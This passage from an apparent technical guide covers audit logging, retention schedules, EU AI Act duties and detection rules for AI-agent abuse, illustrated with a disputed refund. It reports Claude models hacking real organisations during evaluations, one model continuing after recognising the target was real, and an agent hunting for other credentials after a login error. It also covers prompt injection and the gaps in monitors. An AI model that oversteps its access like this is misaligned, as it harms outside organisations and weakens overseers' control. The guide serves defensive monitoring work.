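| Missing | Present | Someone recorded its removal |
| Missing | None | Unexplained loss |

Without a salt, anyone with the log could test guesses about a deleted message, such as whether it was "yes" or contained a particular phone number. A 32-byte random salt makes this infeasible once the company has erased every copy of the salt.

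The company can also let the account owner check one message by giving them that message and its salt. The owner hashes both and compares the result with the commitment.

A removal event doesn't prove that the removal was lawful. An employee could record a false reason to hide an embarrassing message, so someone other than the requester should approve each removal. The fixed fields stay in the chain permanently, which is another reason to use tokens in them instead of customer names.

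### Opening the original content

Support engineers can do most of their work with the searchable log. Investigators who need a message should request it by run and give a case number and a reason. A second person should approve the request, and access should expire when the case closes.

The restricted store should log every read, including the reader, the case and the references opened, in a place readers can't edit. The agent should be able to add content to the store but not read it back, as with the log itself.

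### Field rules for the refund

For the disputed run, the company could apply these rules:

| Content | Rule | What the searchable log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Run, tool call, policy decision and approval identifiers | Keep | r-20931, tc-2, d-881, a-314 |
| Amount, currency, outcome and times | Keep | $240 approved, $420 paid |
| Text on the approver's screen | Keep, because trusted software built it from the arguments | "Refund $240.00 to card-ref-58" |
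| Customer number, including in `lookup_account` | Replace with a keyed token | u-6f20 |
| Card | Keep only the payment service's reference | card-ref-58 |
| Credential | Drop the secret, keep its number | tok-81f0 |
| Chat messages, replies and reasoning | Store elsewhere | References and markers |
| Rest of the account record | Drop | A marker |

The searchable log alone shows that an employee approved $240 and nobody approved $420. A reader can compare two tokens to check whether the agent looked up the signed-in customer's account. The rule for repeated small credits still works, as long as the company writes both tokens after a key change.

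An investigator has to open the message typed during the pause to explain why the agent raised the amount. The company still needs its sign-in records, which may include the device and network address, to find out who typed it.

Dropping the rest of the account record also removes evidence. If the dispute depended on what the agent saw there, such as an old delivery address, the company would need the account database's own history. If the company had already deleted the message from the pause, it could still prove that the refund broke its rule, but could no longer show what led the agent to ask for $420.

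## Deciding what to keep and for how long

The chat message that explains the $420 refund is useful only if it still exists when someone needs it. The retention period, which is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it, depends on how late people discover incidents, how long the law requires or permits storage, and how much storage costs.

In the refund case, the account owner disputed the payment after a week. Other incidents stay hidden for much longer, especially when the people affected don't know anything has happened.

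### Incidents that nobody had noticed

On July 23, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its past cybersecurity evaluations to find out whether its model Claude had ever reached the internet from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs. By July 24, staff had identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The prompts had described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left access open.

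The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, so waiting for a victim to complain would not have worked.

If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 30 days, the oldest one available on July 23 would have been from June 23, and the transcripts of every April run would have been gone. Keeping them for 90 days would have reached back only to April 24, and Anthropic doesn't publish exact dates, so it's unclear whether that would have been enough. Covering all of April would have taken 113 days.

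The transcripts also had to include the models' reasoning, which showed that Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

The length of the delay was partly chance, because a disclosure by OpenAI prompted the search. If OpenAI had published two months later, the April runs would have been about five months old. Anthropic says monitoring its evaluation logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Better monitoring can justify a shorter retention period for problems it is designed to detect, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection.

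A company's own incident history can also make a short retention period look sufficient. If it deletes logs after 30 days, every incident it finds by searching them will be less than 30 days old. The refund company should therefore also look at customer complaints, audit findings and cases at other companies, which can reveal longer delays before discovery.

The period has to cover the time needed to stop deletion as well:

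retention period ≥ longest discovery delay to cover + time to stop deletion

If the delay is 113 days and a company needs two weeks to find and protect the relevant records, the minimum retention period is 127 days.

### What a 10% sample loses

A long retention period doesn't help if sampling already discarded the record. With head sampling, the system decides whether to keep a run when it starts, before anyone knows what the agent will do. A 10% sample therefore loses about 90% of runs, including about 90% of those with rare violations.

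Anthropic's three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. Four runs affected the same organisation, and the other two incidents involved one run each. If Anthropic had kept a random 10% of its transcripts, its chances of having the evidence would have been:

| Evidence kept | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four runs against the same organisation | 1 − 0.9^4 | 34% |
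| The only run in either of the other incidents | 0.1 | 10% |
| At least one run from every incident | 0.344 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.3% |
| None of the six runs | 0.9^6 | 53% |

A 10% sample still works well for common events. If the agent makes two million tool calls a month, 200,000 of them are more than enough to estimate the average response time.

With tail sampling, the system decides whether to keep a run after it ends, so a rule can keep every run with an error, a denied request or a large refund. But a rule only helps if it matches the runs that contain violations. A common rule keeps runs that fail or take unusually long. It could have discarded the run with the disputed refund, because every span finished without an error. A rule that kept runs with outside connections would have preserved the records of Anthropic's incidents, but staff who believed the machines were offline had little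 reason to write one.

A tail sampler that judges one run at a time could also discard every run in a series of small credits.

Tail sampling also requires the company to hold a run's records until it decides whether to keep them. A refund that waits for approval over a weekend may have two traces, and a sampler that handles each trace separately could keep Monday's payment and discard Friday's request. Sampling decisions should therefore apply to the whole run. For head sampling, every service can hash the run identifier and keep the run if the result falls in the lowest tenth of possible values. All services then keep the same runs without communicating.

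Some events should never be sampled:

- the start and end of every run, and any pause or resumption;
- every request, attempt and result for a tool that moves money, sends a message, runs code, or changes data or permissions;
- policy decisions, including denials, as well as approvals, overrides and verifier results;
- the issue, exchange and withdrawal of credentials;
- reads of confidential content;
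- changes to logging, redaction or retention settings, and every deletion.

Control verification depends on this list, because it needs every large refund and not a 10% sample of them.

The company can sample timing details, health checks and debugging output. It should record the sampling rate with each kept item, so that an analyst who finds 12 slow account lookups in a 10% sample can estimate that there were about 120.

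### A storage budget

Before it samples anything, the company should work out what full storage would cost. Suppose it handles 50,000 runs a day. Each run produces 40 events of 2 KB, plus 1 MB of content such as messages, model outputs and tool results:

```
events    50,000 × 40 × 2 KB  =   4 GB a day
content   50,000 × 1 MB       =  50 GB a day

over 180 days
events    180 × 4 GB          = 720 GB
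content   180 × 50 GB         =   9 TB
```

One day of content takes as much space as 12.5 days of events. The company could keep two years of events in 2.92 TB, slightly less than it needs for 60 days of content. If it kept both for the same period, it would either delete events far too early or pay to store a large amount of text that it rarely reads.

Storage may not cost much. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for bulk storage, 180 days of content would cost $180 a month and the events about $14. A store that indexes all the text for fast search can cost many times more. For this company, privacy is a better reason than cost to delete content early, because a thief who copies the store gets every conversation in it.

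The estimate of 1 MB a run also assumes that the company stores each message only once. A harness resends the conversation with every model call, so a log of complete inputs grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If each step of a coding run adds 10 KB and the run has 100 calls, the full inputs add up to:

10 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5 MB

Storing each step once takes 1 MB. The log can then refer to earlier steps by identifier, and investigators can still reconstruct the input to any call.

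AWS recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. It expects operational logs to support incident investigation, but Anthropic's case suggests that even 90 days can be too short for agents that can reach outside systems.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for some companies. Its duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work. The three main logging rules cover only high-risk systems:

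| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes that logged events must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping deployers supervise its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the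 result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows the same wording for deployers. Both rules apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that already have record-keeping duties under EU financial law must keep these logs with their other records.

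A 180-day retention period doesn't meet the six-month minimum, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days. A company that sets retention in days should choose at least 184.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Systems in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit some duties, including Articles 12 and 19, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection.

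The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, since answering customers and paying refunds aren't among those uses. If the same company used an agent to screen job applicants in the EU, that agent probably would be high-risk, and the company would be its deployer. If a supplier ran the agent on its own servers, the supplier might control most of the logs. Their contract should specify who keeps which records and how quickly the other side can get them.

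### Limits on keeping personal data

The 2026 regulation leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force alongside the AI Act. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for logs, but it allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. Possible future use is therefore a weak reason to keep every chat message for seven years.

The two laws are easier to satisfy together if the company separates events from content. The AI Act requires a log of relevant events, but specifies their fields only for remote biometric identification. The company may be able to meet the six-month minimum by keeping events with tokens in place of names, and delete most conversations sooner. It should write down why those events are enough for the three purposes in Article 12, because a regulator could disagree. The events are still personal data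 if the company can link the tokens to customers, so they need a deletion date too.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a default period, which the company can extend if an investigation needs more time. It also suggests longer periods where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions.

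The refund company could combine these ideas in one schedule. Suppose it audits refunds once a year and needs 35 days for the audit, and that nearly all complaints arrive within 75 days:

| Records | Period | Reason | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events except debugging output | 400 days | One year of refunds plus the audit | 1.6 TB |
| Content of ordinary runs | 90 days | Complaints within 75 days, plus 15 days to act on them | 4.5 TB |
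| Content of runs with a large refund, a denial or an override | 400 days | More serious consequences | 0.31 TB extra |
| Debugging output | 14 days | Only developers need it | Depends on sampling |

The third row assumes that 2% of runs qualify. Without debugging output, the total is 6.41 TB, compared with 9.72 TB for keeping all events and content for 180 days, even though this schedule keeps events more than twice as long.

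The extension for selected runs has the same weakness as tail sampling. If someone discovers an unexpected kind of abuse after 90 days, the events will show what the agent did, but the conversation may have been deleted. The company accepts that risk for an agent with two fixed tools. For an agent that can run code or reach the internet, Anthropic's experience supports keeping full transcripts for at least six months.

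### Records needed to read old logs

A log entry from last year may refer to agent version 4.2, rules revision 7 and schema 1.0. Someone who no longer has those three things can read the entry but can't interpret it.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. An investigator who had only the users' messages and Grok's replies could see the behaviour but would have to guess the cause.

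They list the documentation that investigators need beside activity logs, including system versions, change logs, runtime settings and information about tools. With the additions that the refund dispute calls for, the company should keep:

| Companion record | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and random seed | Try to reproduce the agent's behaviour |
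| System prompts and harness code, with a change log | Find out whether an update caused the behaviour |
| Tool definitions, versions and usage instructions | Know what the agent could do and what the developers told it about each tool |
| Tool state before and after a call, such as the balance left to refund | Tell a bad decision from a reasonable response to bad data |
| Policy texts and the rule engine's code | Recompute a policy decision |
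| Schemas and lists of renamed fields | Know whether 420 means dollars or cents |
| Approval screen templates | Check what the approver saw |
| Encryption, token and signature-checking keys | Read content, join tokens and verify checkpoints |

Public documentation also belongs in this archive. A payment service may rewrite its web page after a change, so Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

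The company can't archive a model that an outside provider hosts, and the provider may withdraw it. Even with the same model and settings, a new run may differ from the original. The recorded outputs are therefore the main evidence of what happened, and a rerun only helps test an explanation.

The retention period for a companion record should start when the company stops using it. Suppose revision 7 of the refund rules was in force from March 1 to October 15, 2026. Since the company keeps events for 400 days, it needs the text until November 19, 2027. If it deleted the rules in March 2027, a year after writing them, it could no longer recompute decisions from the summer of 2026. Prompts and rules take up little space, so it's simplest to keep them until every log that refers to them has expired.

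Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That period could end more than nine years after the first logs expire.

Records held by other companies, such as the model provider's copies of calls, also expire. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. The refund company should check its contract and request the provider's copy as soon as a dispute begins.

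### Stopping deletion when a dispute begins

A legal hold suspends deletion of records that may matter to a lawsuit, complaint or investigation. When the account owner disputes the $420 refund, the company should place a hold the same day. The hold should cover:

- events and content from run r-20931 and the customer's other recent runs;
- the approval, the policy decision and the payment ledger entry;
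- sign-in records for the customer's account;
- agent version 4.2, revision 7 of the rules and the other companion records;
- copies held by the model provider and other suppliers.

The sign-in records are easy to forget because another team may delete them on its own schedule.

Each hold needs an owner, a reason, a scope and a review date. A hold on every log in the company would be simple to set up but would keep millions of unrelated conversations for years. The deletion program should check the list of holds before each job and delete nothing if it can't read the list.

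A hold can't recover data that has already been deleted. If a customer complains on day 100 about an ordinary run, the company can still preserve the events, but it will have deleted the conversation on day 90.

Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office may impose a similar duty by ordering a company it supervises to retain all the data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. National authorities can also request access to the automatic logs that a provider of a high-risk system controls.

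A customer may ask for deletion while a hold is in force. The GDPR lets a company refuse an erasure request for data it needs for legal claims. The company should still delete the rest of the customer's data if it has no other reason to keep it.

### Deleting records on schedule

In its non-binding guide to the AI Act's record-keeping rules, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises companies to authorise and document every destruction of records. The guide also says that companies must keep records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises their deletion.

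The refund company can approve the retention schedule once and let a program apply it each night. The program should log each night's deletions in an entry that lists the type of record, the range of dates, the number deleted, the schedule version and any items it skipped because of a hold. Without this entry, an investigator can't tell an expired record from one that somebody removed to hide it.

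Deletion has to reach every copy, including search indexes, backups, message queues and files that analysts downloaded. Backups are the hardest because companies often can't remove a single conversation from them. One solution is to encrypt each day's content with its own key and keep the keys outside the backups. When the content is 90 days old, the company destroys its key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable. Before that, it must re-encrypt any content under a hold or with a longer retention period using a different key, or that content will become unreadable too.

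Append-only storage can cause the opposite problem. A company that mistakenly locks a file for seven years in AWS's compliance mode can't delete it for seven years. Customers' free text shouldn't go into this storage, and the company should test its settings with short retention periods first.

Old events can leave a hash chain without invalidating the later ones. Suppose the company deletes events 1 to 1,000,000. The next hash is:

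h_1,000,001 = H(h_1,000,000 || e_1,000,001)

A verifier needs only h_1,000,000 to continue from that point. The company should keep this hash with the deletion record, and an outside auditor should already hold the same value as a checkpoint. If the deleted range includes events under a hold, the company needs to keep proof that they belonged to the original log, such as a Merkle proof for each event and the root held by the auditor.

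## Writing detections for agent abuse

The stored records let the refund company investigate a complaint, but customers can't complain about abuse they haven't noticed. To find that abuse, the company needs detections, which are rules that search new events and raise an alert when they find a match.

Abuse of an agent can start in three ways. An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page (prompt injection). A user can direct the agent to do harmful work. The agent can exceed its assigned task when nobody is attacking it. For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

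| Abuse | Events that would show it | Fields a rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | The agent reads outside content, then does something the user never requested | Source of the content, whether the company trusts that source, tool, destination |
| Misuse by the user | One harmful request, or several that add up to harm | User, session, account affected, amount paid or data returned |
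| Acting outside its scope | A tool call that the task, permissions and approvals don't cover | Assigned task, permissions in force, approval, resource affected |

The refund company's schema already has most of these fields, but it lacks one for the source of the content. Microsoft recommends recording the source and trust level of each part of the model's input.

Detections should focus on what the agent does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well AI monitors separated harmful runs from harmless ones in synthetic transcripts. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.96 on misuse by users but only 0.52 on planted instructions. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, it scored 0.95 on misuse by users and 0.99 on planted instructions.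 One AI model wrote almost all of the transcripts, so results on real runs could differ.

### A forbidden action

The simplest detection needs only one event. For example, the company could alert whenever the support agent calls any tool other than account lookup or refund.

```
SELECT event_id, run_id, tool_name, sent_at
FROM tool_sent
WHERE agent_id = 'support-agent'
  AND (tool_name IN ('lookup_account', 'issue_refund'))
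      IS NOT TRUE;
```

The last condition also returns calls with no tool name. The query searches calls that the harness sent, so it does not return harmful requests that the agent refused. Many of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested did not distinguish refused requests from harmful actions. On most models, even monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused before doing any harm.

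*AgentSpy* (2026) applies similar rules to an agent's calls to the operating system, where a single call can be enough to report a violation.

This kind of rule misses harmful uses of permitted tools, such as a $180 refund to a thief. It also misses calls that bypass the harness, so the company should also run the rule on the tool gateway's log. Some failures involve no forbidden operation. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), the comparison rules covered file deletion, data uploads and access to system files, but the failures under study included agents that drifted from their role or rewrote their goals.

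### A suspicious sequence

Suppose the company also has a coding agent that reads web pages, opens files and sends web requests. All three are normal parts of its work, but a detection rule should alert if the agent reads untrusted content, then accesses a secret, then sends data to a new destination.

```
SELECT d.run_id, r.event_id AS read_event,
       s.event_id AS secret_event, d.event_id AS send_event
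FROM events AS r
JOIN events AS s ON s.run_id = r.run_id AND s.seq > r.seq
JOIN events AS d ON d.run_id = s.run_id AND d.seq > s.seq
WHERE r.event_type = 'tool.finished'
  AND r.source_trust = 'untrusted'
  AND s.event_type = 'tool.finished'
  AND s.data_class = 'secret'
  AND d.event_type = 'tool.sent'
  AND d.sends_data
  AND NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT 1 FROM known_destinations AS k
        WHERE k.agent_id = d.agent_id
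          AND k.host = d.destination_host);
```

`seq` is the event's position in the run, and `known_destinations` lists the hosts that the agent used before this run. If a transfer has no recorded host, the query treats its destination as new. If the agent reads ten untrusted pages and three secrets before one upload, the query can return 30 rows, so the company should group them into one alert.

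A match doesn't prove that the untrusted page caused the upload, or that the upload contained the secret. An agent that reads public documentation, loads a deployment key and contacts a new server for a legitimate release will also match. The query misses transfers to known hosts, unlabelled secrets, and sequences that continue in another run. If a sub-agent sends the data, the company has to join the runs through the parent run identifier.

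Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, considers rules that match sequences easier to evade than rules that match single outcomes, such as credential access or contact with an unusual destination. It recommends keeping alerts on for those outcomes even when the process belongs to an approved agent. Elastic gives no detection rates. The refund company can easily follow this advice by logging each outcome as a low-priority alert and raising the priority when all three occur in order.

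Published tests of sequence rules are limited. *ChainWatch* (2026) reports that no existing benchmark had labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build towards an attack. It therefore traced published attack scenarios through its rules using illustrative values, so its results can't show how often the rules would work in practice.

### A departure from normal behaviour

The third detection compares a run with the agent's usual behaviour: "Alert if the support agent looks up far more accounts than it normally does." Microsoft suggests similar baselines for tool calls, the volume of retrieved data and the amount of text the model processes.

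Suppose 99.9% of runs by version 4.2 made at most four lookups. The company stores four as the limit for that version and runs:

```
SELECT c.run_id, c.agent_version, c.lookups, b.max_lookups
FROM run_counts AS c
LEFT JOIN baselines AS b
       ON b.agent_id = c.agent_id
      AND b.agent_version = c.agent_version
WHERE c.agent_id = 'support-agent'
  AND (c.lookups <= b.max_lookups) IS NOT TRUE;
```

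Up to 0.1% of ordinary runs will exceed this limit, so a million runs could produce as many as 1,000 alerts even without abuse. The rule also misses abuse that stays within the normal range or was already common when the company measured the baseline.

Short runs provide little data for a baseline. The detector in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) starts scoring only at the 20th event in a session. The benchmark runs had three to five tool calls each, so the researchers had to join many tasks into longer sessions. The refund company would have to combine a customer's runs in the same way. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current agent frameworks don't keep baselines across sessions, so the company would need to build them from its own logs.

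A new model or prompt can make the baseline too low or too high. If version 4.3 has an instruction to recheck the account before every reply, thousands of ordinary runs may exceed four lookups. If the new version usually makes one lookup, a run with four is now unusual but won't trigger an alert under the old limit. The query above returns every run of a version that has no baseline, and the company can combine those results into a single warning.

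*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent after a model change until it has a new baseline. That seems excessive for a support agent with two tools. The company could instead test the new version on a fixed set of recorded requests before release. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting how often two versions choose different outcomes, such as when one answers a request and the other passes it to a person. If they differ on 35 of 500 requests, the drift is 7%, and staff should examine those 35.

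The company should repeat the test regularly, because a hosted model's provider can change the model without changing its version or address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 52% of the code GPT-4 generated ran directly in March 2023, but only 10% did in June, with no version change.

Some changes have only a small effect. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that compares a model's internal activity with successful runs. After they made the agent's output more random, the detector's score fell from 0.818 to 0.793, on the same scale that Pramod and colleagues used. Rebuilding the baseline raised it to 0.814. The model stayed the same, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of replacing one model with another.

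### Counting across many runs

To find small credits that look harmless in separate runs but together exceed the $200 approval limit, such as six payments of $45 to one card, the company can search the payment ledger:

```
SELECT destination, COUNT(*) AS payments,
       SUM(amount_minor) AS total
FROM payments
WHERE currency = 'USD' AND amount_minor <= 20000
  AND paid_at >= now() - INTERVAL '30 days'
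GROUP BY destination
HAVING SUM(amount_minor) > 20000;
```

The identifier used for grouping determines which patterns the query can find. Grouping by card finds several customer accounts that pay into one card, while grouping by customer finds one account that uses several cards. Session identifiers and credential numbers allow other groupings. The company should run the query for at least cards and customers, because either grouping alone can miss the pattern the other finds.

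Sometimes the runs share no identifier. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes how attackers used Claude Code against 30 targets by dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a second model reads the related requests together. In a test with 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, this monitor caught 65.8% of simulated attack campaigns and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor that evaluated each conversation separately caught 55%.

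The advantage is useful but modest. Both monitors did better when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by only ten to one, but in practice abuse may be far rarer than one conversation in 100.

### Twenty abusive runs in a million

Suppose the company's agents complete a million runs, of which 20 are abusive. A detector catches 95% of abusive runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

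```
true alerts     0.95 × 20        = 19
false alerts    0.01 × 999,980   ≈ 10,000
share true      19 ÷ 10,019      ≈ 0.19%
```

Only about one alert in 527 is real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 1,670 hours of work to find 19 abusive runs. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless run in 53,000.

Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common abuse is. Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of harmful runs than real systems do, which makes precision look much better. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, 87% of the runs were failures and a detector's precision was 98%. They calculate that the same detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

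They recommend setting the alert threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. Pramod and colleagues likewise treat review capacity as fixed and look for the monitor that catches the most harm within that limit.

### Adding context and a second review

The company can use the detector as a cheap first filter and check its alerts before staff see them. Suppose context from other records clears 90% of the false alerts but also one real one. A second review by a more capable model then clears 95% of the remaining false alerts and two more real ones:

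| After this step | False alerts | Abusive runs found | Abusive runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 10,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Added context | 1,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Second review | 50 | 16 | 4 |

Staff now have 66 alerts, or 11 hours of work, but the company misses four abusive runs instead of one. Later steps can't recover the run that the first filter missed. The company could reduce the extra misses by sending large payments straight to a person.

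Anthropic measured this trade-off in Claude Code's automatic permission system, where a quick model check decides which tool calls need slower review. Adding the slower review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' use, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the slower review could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

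These rates are for single tool calls. If a harmless run has 40 reviewed calls and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.996^40 ≈ 15%

More context didn't always help Anthropic's reviewer. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. Adding the users' messages reduced these mistaken blocks. Adding the agent's own messages and the tools' results made it worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

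In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted consent that didn't cover the action. The refund company can avoid some of these errors by comparing approval digests.

### Testing a rule-based gate before a model audit

In their October 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested a gate, a set of fixed rules that selects which actions an AI auditor examines. Some rules check the pending action alone, and others match sequences, such as access to sensitive data followed by an outgoing transfer. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reads the agent's recent records and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

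Zhang and colleagues used 303 recorded runs by four models on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes pressure an agent to act unsafely. They kept only runs on which the benchmark's automatic check and its AI judge agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult cases.

Another AI model then revised the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using 80 of the runs. The final test had 149 runs, 81 of them harmful, on tasks that the tuning had not used:

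| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than a full audit and raised half as many false alarms, but it missed 22 harmful runs instead of 15. Tuning changed both the rules and the auditor's instructions, so the resulting improvement can't be credited to the gate alone.

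The detection rate also includes audit requests that the model provider's safety filter rejected because the trace contained harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as a detection, and these rejections account for 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections. Without them, the rate would be at least 55.6%.

The results carried over only partly to new tasks. Detection fell from 95% on the runs used for tuning to 72.8% on the final test, which was still almost twice the rate before tuning. False-alarm rates varied more, from 5.9% (4 of 68 harmless runs) to 24.2% (8 of 33). The higher rate came from a separate set of 74 runs, even though most of the tasks in that set had also appeared in the tuning data. Both rates are imprecise because they are based on so few runs.

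The new tasks also came from the same benchmark and involved the same four models, so the test provides little evidence of how well the gate would handle unfamiliar tools or kinds of abuse. Some of the gate's misses suggest that these would be a problem, such as when it skipped a harmful software upgrade and a command in Python because neither matched its keywords.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated multi-agent systems, one in which an attacker sought a secret key and another in which a compromised agent tried to destroy a database. The gated audit flagged all 20 attacks and none of the 20 harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues say future tests should include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are more likely to cause false alarms.

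At the final test's false-alarm rate, a million runs, 20 of them abusive, would produce about 59,000 false alerts and 15 real ones. The refund company could use the method to choose runs for further review, but not to page someone for every flagged run.

### What an alert must contain

A responder should be able to decide what to do without reading the whole trace. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a message to a person state the outcome at stake, a question they can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide by itself. With the evidence added, an alert from the sequence rule might read:

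```
alert        al-2041, severity 8 of 10
rule         secret-after-untrusted-read, version 1.4
at stake     a deployment key may have left the company
run          r-31177, coding-agent 2.6, still running
principal    employee-52
evidence     14 web page, 17 key read, 21 upload
destination  files.example, not seen before
unknown      whether the upload contained the key
question     Stop the run and replace the key?
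options      stop and replace; stop only; allow
recommended  stop and replace
decide by    15:32 UTC, on-call engineer
if no reply  pause the run
```

The alert should link to the events but leave out the key, because more people may see alerts than can open the restricted store. The "unknown" line helps the responder tell a suspected leak from a confirmed one.

The severity score helps staff decide which alert to open first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a scale on which 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, 7 is deleting rows from a live database, and 0 is a reversible change to local files.

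The alert should list every event that matched, because the first suspicious event may not be the harmful one. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on misuse by users, allowing each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless runs. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful transcripts, but the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm in only 14% to 50% of them. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparation.

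The last two lines of the alert name who must decide and what happens if they don't. This makes it less likely that a correct alert will fail to stop the activity, as happened at OpenAI on June 27.

### Replaying recorded and synthetic cases

The company should first run each new rule on the last 30 days of events without sending alerts. This test shows how many alerts staff would receive, and checking a sample of them shows how many are false. The test can't show how much abuse the rule misses, because the company may have no known cases from that period.

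The company needs synthetic cases for that. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) added 26 types of anomaly to logs and labelled the individual events in each one. Labels like these let a tester check whether a rule found the right events as well as the right run. Elastic replayed the Hugging Face intrusion with mock data based on public reports to demonstrate its product, but it didn't measure a detection rate.

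Each synthetic attack should have harmless versions that differ in one detail. For the sequence rule, the tests could include:

| Case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Untrusted page, key read, upload to a new host | Alert |
| Same events, but the upload comes first | No alert |
| Same events, but the host is known | No alert |
| The agent requests the upload but the harness never sends it | No alert |
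| Same events, but the log doesn't record the host | Alert |
| The run pauses before the upload and resumes in a new trace | Alert |

These cases complement the schema tests, which check whether the rule can find its fields. A separate control test has to check whether a safeguard would have blocked the upload.

A few successful tests don't establish a high detection rate. If a rule catches all 20 synthetic attacks, its true rate on similar attacks could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Real attacks may also differ from the ones the company invented.

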